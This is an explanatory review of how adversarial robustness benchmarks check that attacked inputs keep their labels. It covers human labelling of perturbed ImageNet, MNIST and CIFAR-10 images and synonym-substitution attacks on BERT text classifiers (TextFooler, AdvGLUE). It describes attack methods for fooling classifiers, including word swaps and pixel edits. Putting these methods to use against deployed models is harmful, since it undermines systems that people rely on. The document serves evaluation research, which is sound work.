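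Inspecting images carefully after collecting them seems to help. ImageNet-A collected photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong, and people then selected clear pictures of single objects. Guo estimates that 10% of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong, about the same as in ImageNet. ImageNet-Hard removed 2,280 images with debatable labels, yet 32% of its images from ImageNet still have no correct label among the accepted answers.

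### The bird-or-bicycle contest

An evaluator can choose a task on which people rarely disagree instead of cleaning up an existing dataset. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest with such a task in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. Defenders would submit classifiers that tell birds from bicycles, and attackers would try to fool them with any image, including a new photograph, a 3D render or an altered picture. Because there was no limit on the changes, an image's original label might no longer apply, so people would have to label every submission.

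Some images are ambiguous even though the contest's classes are far apart. The announcement, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018), gives the example of a bird riding a bicycle. The contest therefore had a third category, "ambiguous / not obvious", and images in it counted for neither side.

At least three people, whom the organisers called taskers, would examine each submission. They first answered whether the image contained a bird or any depiction of one, then answered the same question for a bicycle. To choose either of the strongest answers, "definitely yes" or "definitely no", a tasker also had to be confident that no other tasker would guess the opposite. They then outlined the largest bird or bicycle and judged whether it was complete, unobstructed and real. An image was valid only if every tasker answered "definitely yes" for one class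 and "definitely no" for the other, the object passed all these checks, and it filled at least half the picture.

A classifier could output "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". It lost if it made a single *confident mistake*, the organisers' term for giving the wrong class for a valid image. Abstaining on an attacker's image was always safe. To stop defenders from submitting a classifier that always abstained, the organisers required each classifier to answer at least 80% of a private set of clean images and get every answer right. This guarantees some usefulness on ordinary images but none under attack, since a classifier that recognised attackers' images and abstained on all of them would win.

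Each week, the organisers would publish the attacks and send them to the taskers. A defender who thought an accepted image was ambiguous could appeal to a review board. An attacker whose image was rejected could appeal only in exceptional cases, because it would usually be easier to submit a similar one. The first classifier to survive 90 days would win half the prize money, after the board had checked that every rejected image was invalid.

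This contest appears never to have opened. The organisers first ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two that changed pixel values and one that rotated and shifted images. Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a copy of the project's page, shows that an undefended classifier scored 100% on clean images and 1.6% under one of the pixel attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a defence that scored 100% on all three attacks. The organisers wrote in April 2020 that they were verifying this result and preparing to launch the full contest. Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a listing of open-source projects, dates the last code change to September 2020.

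The idea also did not become standard practice. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, write that unrestricted attacks have had "some study", while the vast majority of research kept to small pixel distances. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote both papers. The questionnaire remains a good model for selecting clear images, but there seems to be no evidence of how often taskers would have agreed on images from determined attackers.

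### Confusing one breed with another

Birds and bicycles also avoid ImageNet's problem of having many similar classes. ImageNet has 130 classes of canines, mostly dog breeds, and an attack that makes a classifier mistake one terrier breed for another counts the same as one that makes it mistake a terrier for a truck.

Ozbulak, Pintor and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, examined which wrong classes attacked images end up in. They kept the 19,025 validation images that all seven of their networks classified correctly. They attacked each image using one network and tested the result on the others, collecting 289,244 cases in which another network was fooled. In 71.1% of these cases, the wrong class was one that the fooled network had ranked second to fifth for the unaltered image.

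They also used ImageNet's class hierarchy to check how often the wrong class came from the same group as the correct one. The last column of the table gives the share expected if the wrong class were picked at random from the other 999.

| Group | Classes in group | Wrong class from same group | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
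| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Hoofed mammals | 17 | 44.3% | 1.6% |

Many errors would fall in the large canine group anyway, but far fewer than this, and the effect is even stronger for the small groups. One of the two attacks could change pixel values by up to 38/255, almost ten times RobustBench's limit for ImageNet, so the exact shares may differ in a standard evaluation. The study also did not have people check whether the changed images kept their labels.

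Ozbulak and colleagues call many of these cases plausible misclassifications and ask whether they should count as adversarial successes. They point out that confusing two brown dog breeds matters far less than misreading a road sign in a self-driving car. Such cases are also hard to score, because a panel of ordinary people often can't tell whether a changed photograph still shows the original breed, so it can't establish the true label. Even the original label may be unreliable. One ImageNet photograph is labeled "Saharan horned viper", but Volkov and colleagues traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah and concluded that it showed a sidewinder, a different snake that looks nearly identical to non-experts.

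On the other hand, the class list is part of the task. A clinic that chooses an antivenom by species must identify the snake correctly, so it should worry about errors between lookalikes. If the original label is reliable and the change is too small to alter the visible markings, the classifier has made a real mistake, even if a layperson wouldn't notice it.

It seems best to let the intended use decide, and to report both the rate for all errors and the rate for errors that leave the group. Measuring the second rate requires a separate attack designed to leave the group. Of the 53,294 successes that started from canine images, 8,205 ended outside the group, but the attacks were not designed to do this. An attacker with that goal would probably succeed more often, so filtering the results of an ordinary attack may make the classifier look safer than it is. The groups are also crude, because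 calling a Chihuahua a wolf counts as an error within the canine group, while calling it a cat counts as leaving the group.

### When people pick images to fool classifiers

People who look for a classifier's mistakes also collect many images with no clear answer. *Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes CATS4ML, a public data challenge that measured this. Participants searched a large collection of photographs for images they thought a classifier would get wrong for one of 23 labels, such as "bird", "muffin" or "nurse", and submitted them unaltered. Ten people submitted 10,668 different image-label pairs.

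For each pair, 19 annotators from the United States, India and Canada said that the label applied, that it did not, or that they were unsure. The organisers also ran six classifiers. If a classifier disagreed with the majority, or the annotators disagreed among themselves, another 14 annotators saw a machine's answer and judged whether it was correct. The organisers called a pair clear if at least 66% of the combined votes were for the same answer, yes or no.

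By this rule, the label clearly applied to 40.3% of the pairs, clearly did not apply to 21.2%, and was ambiguous for the remaining 38.5%. The organisers could say whether a classifier was wrong only on the 6,564 clear pairs. All six classifiers were wrong on 710 of these (10.8%), and at least one was wrong on 72.8%. If the organisers had accepted the participants' own judgement, they would also have counted errors on 4,104 pairs that had no agreed answer.

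"Bird" was one of the two classes in the contest because people recognise birds easily, yet 1,433 of the 2,781 pairs with that label were ambiguous. Annotators disagreed about paintings, team mascots and whole roast chickens. For one drawing, 92% of the American annotators said it was a bird and 86% of the Indian annotators were unsure. The contest's requirement of a real, live bird would have settled most such cases, so the ambiguity comes partly from the question annotators were asked.

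The wording of the question also affected the labels. Of the 8,326 pairs annotated in both rounds, 35.8% changed category between clear yes, clear no and ambiguous. Nearly all of these moved into or out of the ambiguous category, and only 15 switched between clear yes and clear no. The pairs annotated twice were the more contentious ones, so the figure would be lower for ordinary photographs. Still, the results suggest that an evaluator can trust a clear label more than the exact boundary of the ambiguous group, and should ask the same question before and after the attack.

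### The cost of keeping only clear inputs

Strict selection shrinks the test set and makes it easier. Ozbulak and colleagues kept only the images that all seven of their networks classified correctly, which left 38% of the ImageNet validation set. This suits a comparison of attacks, but the selection depends on the networks, so adding an eighth would change the test set. A selection based on human labels stays the same when the evaluator adds more classifiers.

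The images that remain are probably further from the class boundaries. On the number line from the previous section, excluding inputs near the true boundary removed false successes, but it also removed starting points from which the attacker could cause real errors. The same should happen with photographs. The contest would have excluded pictures of birds half hidden by a branch or cut off by the edge of the frame, and a wildlife camera takes many pictures like that.

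Brown and Olsson wanted the task to be as easy as possible for defenders, which makes a failure informative. If a classifier confidently calls an obvious bird a bicycle, an ambiguous label can't explain the error. A pass is weaker evidence, because the classifier may still fail on partly hidden birds, and the score doesn't measure how often it does.

Evaluators can restore some of the excluded images by giving them better labels. If a photograph shows several objects, they can accept any valid label and count an attack as successful only if the classifier's output is outside that set. For the photograph of the mouse on the desk, the attacker would then have to produce a label like "goldfish". This works only if the list of valid labels is nearly complete, because an attack that produces the label of an object the annotators missed would be wrongly counted as a success. It also makes the test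 more lenient for crowded pictures, which have more correct labels. Volkov and colleagues instead propose cropping the photograph around one object so that only one label applies.

Images that remain ambiguous after relabelling are harder to use, because neither of the competing answers has been shown to be wrong. An evaluator can reasonably test whether the classifier abstains or reports low confidence on these images, but that test needs a separate score.

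For the rest, the simplest solution is to sort the starting inputs into groups before the attack and report a score for each. Suppose a classifier has 60% robust accuracy on the 59% of ImageNet images with one clear label, and 35% on the others with corrected labels. (These two accuracies are invented.) Its overall robust accuracy is about 50%. An evaluator who kept only the clear images would publish 60%, which is fair for those images but overstates what a user should expect from the classifier.

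## Checking whether a limit on pixel changes preserves the label

An attack can change an image until its original label no longer fits, even if that label was clear at the start. An evaluator can test whether a distance limit prevents this by having people label the images from an ordinary attack, or by deliberately trying to change an image's correct label within the limit. Tramèr and colleagues took the second approach.

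MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits, white on a black background. Each image has 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Researchers have built MNIST classifiers that withstand changes of up to 0.3 or even 0.4 to every pixel. On a scale from 0 to 255, these limits are about 77 and 102, roughly ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

### Turning one digit into another

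*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same study, describes the program that made most of the images. The program starts with a test digit, such as a 1, and searches the training images for a different digit that looks similar. To get a closer match, it may rotate a training image by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to 6 pixels, slant it by up to 20% or resize it by up to 50%. These changes should not alter which digit the image shows. The program then brings the value of every pixel in the image of the 1 as close to the best match as the limit allows.

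When an image of one digit is changed toward another under a limit of 0.3, a stroke found only in the new digit can brighten from 0 to 0.3, and a stroke found only in the old digit can fade from 1 to 0.7. The old stroke is still much brighter. Under a limit of 0.4, the two strokes can reach 0.4 and 0.6, so it becomes much harder to tell which digit the image shows.

Another version of the program changes as few pixels as possible, but can change each one by any amount (an ℓ0 attack). It marks the pixels that differ strongly between the two digits, groups them into patches and tries different combinations of patches. A neural network trained to generate digits then scores how much each result looks like the new digit, and the program uses these scores to leave out unnecessary patches. The successful images differed from the originals in about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

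One of the researchers also changed 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues considered a label changed if at least 70% of the people chose the same new digit.

| Images | Label changed |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| Few pixels changed, by program | 55% |
| Limit 0.3, by program | 21% |
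| Limit 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Limit 0.4, by program | 37% |
| Limit 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Everyone agreed on the labels of 98 of the 100 unaltered images, and more than 90% of people agreed on the other two, so the starting digits were not the cause.

An evaluator who tested the 0.4 limit with the program alone would have concluded that it preserves most labels. The hand-edited images show that it doesn't, and that the program was not very good at changing labels. All such tests have this weakness, because a failure to change the label may reflect a lack of skill. At 0.3, the person with the editor did only slightly better than the program, which is better evidence that this limit usually preserves the label than the program's result alone.

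### When people agree on neither digit

For two sets of 100 images, Jacobsen and colleagues also report how many images people disagreed about, which these success rates don't show. When the program changed only a few pixels, at least 70% of people agreed on a new digit for 48 images and on the original digit for 34, but they reached no such agreement on the other 18. At the 0.3 limit, at least 70% agreed on a new digit for 14 images and on the original for 74, with no such agreement on the other 12. So 26 of the 100 images at the 0.3 limit were invalid examples, 12 of them because they were ambiguous.

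The 48 and 14 do not match the 55% and 21% in the table, most likely because the table uses the most common answer for each image, even if fewer than 70% of people gave it. If so, a new digit was the most common answer for seven of the 18 undecided images in one set and seven of the 12 in the other. Tramèr and colleagues say that the 55 images met the 70% rule, but they also report 34 unchanged and 18 undecided images, which makes 107 in a set of 100. The earlier figures of 48% and 14% seem safer for a rate under the 70% rule.

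Each image also received few votes. In the earlier version, 40 people each labelled 50 changed images, giving 2,000 votes for 200 images. If these were spread evenly, each image had ten votes, and a single vote could move it into or out of the undecided group.

### A guarantee that the output stays the same

Some researchers prove that a classifier is robust instead of attacking it. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues published an MNIST classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at a limit of 0.4. For 87% of the test images, they proved that the classifier outputs the original label on every version within the limit. If the evaluator keeps the original labels, no attack within this limit can lower the score below 87%.

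Tramèr and colleagues ran this classifier on their digits at the 0.4 limit. Its output matched the original label on 96 of the 100 images made by the program, but matched people's labels on only 63 of them (their introduction gives 60%). On the 50 hand-edited images, the classifier agreed with people 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

The success rates in the table explain these numbers. People saw a new digit in 37% of the program's images and 88% of the hand-edited ones. Copying the original labels would therefore match people's answers on the remaining 63% and 12%, which are exactly the classifier's scores. The proof is correct, but it only guarantees that the output stays the same, and the output should have changed on the images where people saw a new digit.

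Jacobsen and colleagues explain how a rounding step can make a classifier over-robust in this way. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a classifier can begin by rounding each pixel to black or white without losing much accuracy. Rounding makes the classifier very robust, because a change of 0.4 can't push a black pixel past 0.5. But if an attacker draws a new stroke with a brightness of 0.4, people can see the stroke while the rounding step erases it.

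Other defended classifiers had the same problem. Binary-ABS, which also rounds its inputs, had a reported robust accuracy of 60% at a limit of 0.4. On the images whose label had changed at this limit, it agreed with people only 8% of the time, compared with 51% for an undefended network. Tramèr and colleagues also trained classifiers against attacks of increasing size, from 0 to 0.4. Those trained against larger attacks agreed with people less often on digits whose label had changed. Even those trained against attacks smaller than 0.1 did worse than the undefended network.

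They chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which classifiers could withstand such large changes. They expect the same problem on photographs once classifiers become robust enough. As early evidence, they cite a 2018 study in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people who were labelling CIFAR-10 images. That is about three times the standard limit of 8/255, so the study doesn't settle whether the standard limit is small enough to preserve the label.

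### What an ordinary attack does to CIFAR-10 images

Bartoldson and colleagues tested the 8/255 limit by having three people label the 2,629 images with which an ordinary attack had fooled the classifier. The raters worked on a web page at their own pace over several days. For each image, they picked one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the unaltered photograph. Their instructions were to count SUVs as automobiles, only big trucks as trucks, and pickups as neither.

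GPT-4 was given similar instructions and served as a fourth rater for the attacked images. It chose the original label for 1,160 of them, or 44%. The three human raters did better, but each was at least 21% less accurate on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones, with an average drop of 25%.

The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one rater chose it with high confidence. A single unsure answer was not enough, because it could have been a lucky guess. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. The rule favors the attack, since an image originally labeled "horse" is valid if one rater confidently chooses "horse", even if the other three all choose "dog". More images would probably be invalid under a majority vote.

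About 284 of the invalid images (39%) are classed as "deceptive", meaning that most people chose the same wrong label as the classifier. In the printed examples, the attack had given the animals features of birds, deer or dogs that were absent from the original photographs. Deceptive images are label-changed examples, and the classifier's output on them was correct by most raters' judgement. The other invalid images are ambiguous. Because the definition of "deceptive" also requires the classifier to agree with people, it would miss a label-changed image that most people called a dog and the classifier labelled a frog.

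They also estimated people's accuracy on the whole attacked test set. The three people chose the original label for an average of about 1,675 of the 2,629 images. If they had also got the other 7,371 images right, their average accuracy would have been 90.46%, which is the upper limit for an average rater. A classifier could in principle do better. By the study's own rule, 9,273 of the 10,000 images still fit their original label, so getting all of those right would give a score of at least 92.73%.

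The researchers reached a similar number with a second method. They trained classifiers of many sizes on different amounts of data, fitted a curve to the results and extrapolated it. The curve levels off near 90%, even assuming unlimited computing power and perfect synthetic training images. This supports the idea that some attacked images have no recoverable label. But the match may be partly coincidence, because the curve extends far beyond any classifier they trained and the human estimate comes from only three people.

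### How far to trust the 727

The raters knew that every image in the main set had been attacked, and they belonged to the team that was studying whether the benchmark had a limit. It's hard to say which way this biased the count of invalid images. Someone who knows that an attack may have made a horse look like a dog might look harder for the horse, and so find fewer invalid images than someone who doesn't know, but a rater who expects the attack to destroy labels might give up sooner and find more. The web page also displayed a running score, so the raters could learn from their mistakes. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that three raters are few, and they put some of the images in an online quiz so that others could add to the evidence.

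The validity rule also doesn't use the raters' answers on the unaltered photographs. If raters couldn't identify a blurry bird before the attack, the attacked version may count as invalid even though the attack wasn't the cause. Comparing the two sets of answers would separate these cases from those where the attack changed the label.

Nobody labelled the 7,371 images on which the classifier was still correct, so the 90.46% estimate assumes that people would label all of them correctly. Some could be cases of over-robustness, though these are probably rare among AutoAttack's images because AutoAttack tries to change the classifier's prediction, not the label. But the hand-edited digits suggest that a person trying to change the label might find more such cases within the limit. We therefore can't tell from the 727 images how many CIFAR-10 labels an attacker could change at 8/255.

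The count also depends on the classifier, because a different classifier would fail on different images and so have a different set of invalid ones. This is a problem for the researchers' proposal to remove the 727 photographs from the test set, which raises their own classifier's robust accuracy to 79.49%. An attack on another classifier might turn one of those photographs into an image that clearly shows a horse but that the classifier calls a ship, and an evaluator using the reduced test set would miss this failure.

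Removing the photographs may overstate even the original classifier's robustness, because running the attack again might find failures that people would accept as valid.

### Why attacks on robust classifiers change more labels

An ordinary classifier's output depends partly on faint patterns that people don't notice. An attacker can alter these patterns without visibly changing the animal or digit, so the original label is still correct. The usual defence, *adversarial training*, trains the classifier on attacked images paired with their original labels, which makes its output depend less on the faint patterns. The attacker then has to alter features that people also use, such as the shape of an ear or the top stroke of a 7, to change the output.

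In *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic* (2018), Matyasko and Chau paired an MNIST classifier with a second network, the critic, which learned to distinguish attacked images from real images of the attack's target class. They then trained the classifier so that attacks on it would produce images the critic would classify as real. If this works, an attacker can get the classifier to label a 1 as a 7 only by making the image look like a real 7.

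To test this, they attacked the 10,000 test digits until each classifier was as confident in the wrong digit as it had been in the right one. They then had 400 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, label the altered images. The table gives the figures for one of their two network designs. The size of the change is measured by ℓ2 distance, relative to the size of the original image.

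| Training method | Average size of change | People chose the attack's target | People kept the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.3% | 0.57% | 98.74% |
| Adversarial training | 29.9% | 19.02% | 77.21% |
| Virtual adversarial training | 35.5% | 35.08% | 59.68% |
| Margin maximisation | 45.3% | 60.47% | 34.52% |
| Adversary critic | 57.5% | 87.99% | 9.86% |

The other design, a small network called LeNet-5, gave the same order, with the share of changed labels rising from 2.54% to 92.29%. The usual calculation would count all of these images as classifier failures, but for the most robust classifier in the table, people would call only about one in ten a real mistake.

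Each image had only one annotator, so Matyasko and Chau couldn't tell ambiguous images from careless answers. The attack also had no limit on the total size of the change, which is a bigger problem for an evaluator. Robust classifiers required larger changes, which are more likely to alter a label whichever classifier is attacked. Many of these attacks would have failed in a benchmark with a fixed limit.

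In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared changes of the same size. They used photographs from nine animal categories, such as dog, bird and crab, and four versions of the same network. One version had ordinary training, and the other three had adversarial training against ℓ2 changes of up to 1, 3 or 10. They attacked each version and showed the results to 119 people, who saw each image for a fifth of a second and then picked one of the nine categories.

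At an ℓ2 distance of 30, attacks on the ordinary network hardly affected people's answers, but after attacks on the network trained at a distance of 3, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. Many of the images had therefore clearly moved into a new class, though some may have been ambiguous enough for people to disagree about the new category.

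The short viewing time doesn't seem to explain the result, because the effect was about the same for times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds. The raters in the CIFAR-10 study could look for as long as they liked and were still often wrong. An evaluator should still give people plenty of time, because in a 2018 study cited by Bartoldson and colleagues, attacks on ordinary networks fooled people only when they had to answer quickly.

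A distance of 30 is much larger than robustness benchmarks usually allow. On photographs of this size, it is equivalent to changing every colour value by about 20/255, while RobustBench's ImageNet limit of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 distance of at most about 6. So the experiment doesn't show that the usual ImageNet limit changes labels. Robust classifiers also seem to make real mistakes at some smaller distances, where most people are still right. People's answers changed as often as a similar robust network's only when the changes to the image were about twice as large.

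The experiment shows that random noise is a poor way to test a limit. Gaziv and colleagues chose a limit of 30 because people can still recognise photographs after random changes of that size. An evaluator who tested this limit with random noise, or with attacks on an undefended network, would have wrongly concluded that it preserves the label.

Robustness and label changes don't always increase together. Attacks of the same size changed people's answers less when they targeted the network trained at 10 than the one trained at 3, and it isn't clear why. A classifier's robust accuracy alone is therefore not enough to estimate the number of invalid images.

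Adversarial training can also create invalid images. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that the attack used in training had turned into something between a horse and a dog. The label was still "horse", so training on this image would teach the classifier to keep answering "horse" when the picture has become unclear. They give this only as a preliminary example and didn't count how many training images were affected.

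### What RobustBench corrects

The CIFAR-10 classifier from that study was still first on RobustBench in April 2026, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. RobustBench ranks classifiers by the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has demonstrated. A version of the same classifier with an added component called MeanSparse was second. Its robust accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack, the figure Bunzel's comparison uses, but a further attack lowered it to 73.10%.

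The RobustBench table also has a column that warns when AutoAttack's result may be unreliable, but it has no column for invalid images and makes no correction for them. A stronger attack therefore lowers a classifier's score even if it succeeds by changing a picture of a horse into a picture of a dog, and the score stays at the lower value if people later find that some of the failures were invalid.

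Invalid failures could affect the ranking, since the first and fifth classifiers are only 302 images apart. If the leading classifiers have about the same number of invalid failures, correcting for them would leave the order unchanged. But if the numbers differ by a few hundred, some classifiers may be in the wrong order. To find out, people would have to label each classifier's failures.

A sample is enough for a rough check. If about 28% of a classifier's failures are invalid, as in the CIFAR-10 study, labelling 200 randomly chosen failures will usually give an estimate within about 6 percentage points of the true share. The evaluator should draw a separate sample for each classifier and include the most robust one, because its failures are the most likely to be invalid. To look for over-robustness, someone can also edit other images by hand, within the limit, to try to change their labels.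 If they try 50 randomly chosen images and fail on all of them, the share of labels they could change is probably below 6%, although a more skilled editor might be able to change more.

If many labels change, the evaluator can lower the limit, but no single value will suit every image. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than other pairs.

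## Checking whether a reworded text keeps its label

Text has no close equivalent of a limit like 8/255, because the number of words changed doesn't determine whether the label still holds. Changing a single word can turn praise into a complaint. Rewording is a *semantic perturbation*, a change to content or wording that isn't limited by a small numerical distance. Most attack programs therefore try to protect the label indirectly, by requiring the new text to mean the same as the old one.

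### Keeping the meaning and keeping the label

Two texts with the same meaning usually have the same label. But in a task that Morris and colleagues imagine, where a classifier identifies which period a text's English comes from, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the label without changing the meaning.

The opposite case, where the rewording changes the meaning but the label still holds, is probably more common. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) quote part of a film review that calls the film one of the "dullest" the writer has ever seen. An attack program replaced "dullest" with "neatest", which reverses the sentence, and the classifier's output changed from negative to positive. But people who read the whole changed review gave it the most negative rating available. The changed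 review is therefore a valid adversarial example, even though it would fail any reasonable test of whether the meaning was preserved.

A check on meaning can therefore accept a text whose label has changed, or reject one whose label is still correct. For sentiment, the second mistake seems to be the bigger problem.

### Four constraints on a reworded text

Morris and colleagues define a successful attack on text as one that fools the classifier and satisfies constraints that depend on the situation. They illustrate four kinds of constraint with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

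| Constraint | What it requires | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "summer's day" becomes "winter's day" |
| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammar errors | "compare" becomes "compares" |
| Overlap | Few characters differ | "summer's" becomes "5umm3r's" |
| Non-suspicion | The text looks unaltered | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna" |

Only the first constraint has much to do with the label. The others depend on what the attacker needs. Someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a detector needs correct grammar, but people who download a pirated PDF know that someone has altered it and don't mind. A clumsy sentence can still be a valid example. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the changed texts, yet they gave most of the changed texts their original label.

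Morris and colleagues tested two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with near-synonyms until the classifier's output changes. They had ten Mechanical Turk workers judge each of 100 successful examples for every combination of attack and dataset.

Earlier studies often asked people how "similar" the two texts were. This wording favours the attack, because two sentences that differ by one word look similar even if that word changes the meaning. People would probably rate "summer's day" and "winter's day" as similar, for example. Morris and colleagues instead highlighted the differences and asked workers to rate their agreement that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

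One proposed standard for preserved meaning is a mean rating of at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70.

These means hide a lot of disagreement. On average, the most popular of the five answers received only about five of the ten votes. A mean near 3 could mean that everyone was unsure or that half the workers agreed and half disagreed, so the individual votes are more useful than the mean.

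### Resetting the similarity thresholds

People can't check every word an attack program tries, so the program uses a similarity score. A language model or similar program turns each word or sentence into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for items with related meanings. *Cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between two of these lists, treated as vectors, and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. TextFooler accepted replacement words with a similarity of at least 0.5, while GeneticAttack required 0.75.

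Some papers give a maximum distance instead. If both vectors have length 1, the conversion is

distance² = 2 − 2 × cosine similarity.

A similarity of 0.5 is therefore a distance of 1, and 0.75 is a distance of about 0.71.

To choose new thresholds, Morris and colleagues first showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they set the word threshold at 0.9, or a distance of about 0.45. They then generated examples at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ten ratings for each of 100 examples at every threshold. At 0.98, the workers agreed on average that the meaning was preserved.

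They added these thresholds and an automatic grammar checker, LanguageTool, to TextFooler and called the result TFAdjusted. The table compares the two attacks on BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification. In the last two datasets, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Attack success, TextFooler | Attack success, TFAdjusted |
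|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (sentences from film reviews) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Removing the word threshold had the largest effect. It brought attack success on IMDB back up to 87.1%, compared with 45.0% for removing the sentence threshold and 15.0% for removing the grammar checker.

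Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are relatively robust to current synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. That conclusion is fair, but we can't infer from it how many of TextFooler's successes had invalid labels, because the new thresholds measure meaning rather than label validity.

TextFooler succeeded on nine of their ten randomly chosen film-review sentences, and TFAdjusted on only one. TFAdjusted's strict thresholds blocked a change from "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals", which a reader could easily take as a complaint. But they also blocked a change from "passable date film" to "presentable date film", and it's hard to see why this would change anyone's view of the review.

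Other studies suggest that many of the blocked examples were valid. Mozes and colleagues found that 93% of TextFooler's successful changes to IMDB reviews kept the sentiment. For shorter texts, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people gave TextFooler's examples the original label 85.9% of the time. The attacks targeted different classifiers, so combining the studies' numbers would be risky. Still, on IMDB the success rate for valid examples is probably much closer to 85% than to 13.9%.

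### When looser constraints look like a better attack

TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but TextFooler also accepted replacement words that were less similar to the originals. Because the two attacks worked under different constraints, the higher rate doesn't show that TextFooler's search method was better.

TextFooler uses a greedy search, which ranks words by their importance to the classifier and replaces them one at a time. GeneticAttack keeps a group of altered texts and repeatedly changes and combines the most promising ones. Morris and colleagues ran both searches on 1,000 film-review sentences under the same constraints.

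| Constraints | Success, greedy search | Success, genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| TFAdjusted's | 10.6% | 12.0% |

The genetic search was slightly better under both sets of constraints but far slower. Under the strict constraints, it queried the classifier about 4,400 times per text, compared with 27 for the greedy search.

Changing the constraints moved the success rate by more than 80 percentage points, while changing the search moved it by less than 4. An evaluator therefore can't conclude much from two published success rates without knowing how strictly each attack limited its changes. This also applies when two teams test different classifiers, since one classifier may look more robust only because the attack on it had stricter constraints.

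### The filters behind Adversarial GLUE

Another approach is to let the attacks run and remove bad examples afterwards. Wang and colleagues did this for their benchmark, AdvGLUE, which covers sentiment (SST-2), duplicate questions (QQP) and three tasks about whether one text supports or answers another (MNLI, QNLI and RTE). They attacked three classifiers: BERT, the related model RoBERTa, and a combination of several RoBERTa models. Each successful example then had to pass four filters in order.

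1. *Transfer.* An example made to fool one classifier must also fool the other two.
2. *Share of words changed.* If the attack replaced individual words, it may have changed no more than 15% of them. For rewritten sentences, an automatic similarity score picks the closest ones.
3. *Agreement.* At least four of the five annotators must agree. Such a requirement is called a *consensus rule*.
4. *Original label.* Their majority label must match the original one.

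To qualify, annotators had to answer at least 85% of 20 unaltered practice examples correctly. On MNLI, only 33 of 100 workers managed it.

Wang and colleagues report that around 90% of the adversarial examples changed the original meaning or misled the annotators too. An appendix gives the share each filter removed for the five attacks that change individual words. The table shows the averages as percentages of all successful examples.

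| Task | Did not transfer | Too many words changed | Annotators disagreed | Label changed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| QQP | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| MNLI | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| QNLI | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| RTE | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 |

These figures don't support the headline claim. The two automatic filters removed 77–85% of the examples before annotators saw them, and nobody knows how many of those were invalid. Annotators rejected only 10–14% of the total and confirmed 5–10% as valid.

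The transfer filter doesn't check whether a reworded text keeps its label. In one of the benchmark's examples, an attack changes "bubble" to "bybble" and the classifier then labels a positive review negative. If only one of the three classifiers had made this mistake, the filter would have removed the example, even though that classifier would still have been wrong. Wang and colleagues had a good reason to use the filter, since they wanted a test that would be hard for many classifiers, but someone evaluating a single classifier should leave it out.

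The 15% limit on changed words is a rough check of whether the meaning survived, since replacing "good" with "bad" changes only one word but can reverse the label. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words changed and whether people chose the original label.

### What the annotators rejected

Annotators rejected 53% to 71% of the examples they saw, depending on the task. This is still a large share, but it isn't safe to assume the same rate for the examples that the automatic filters removed.

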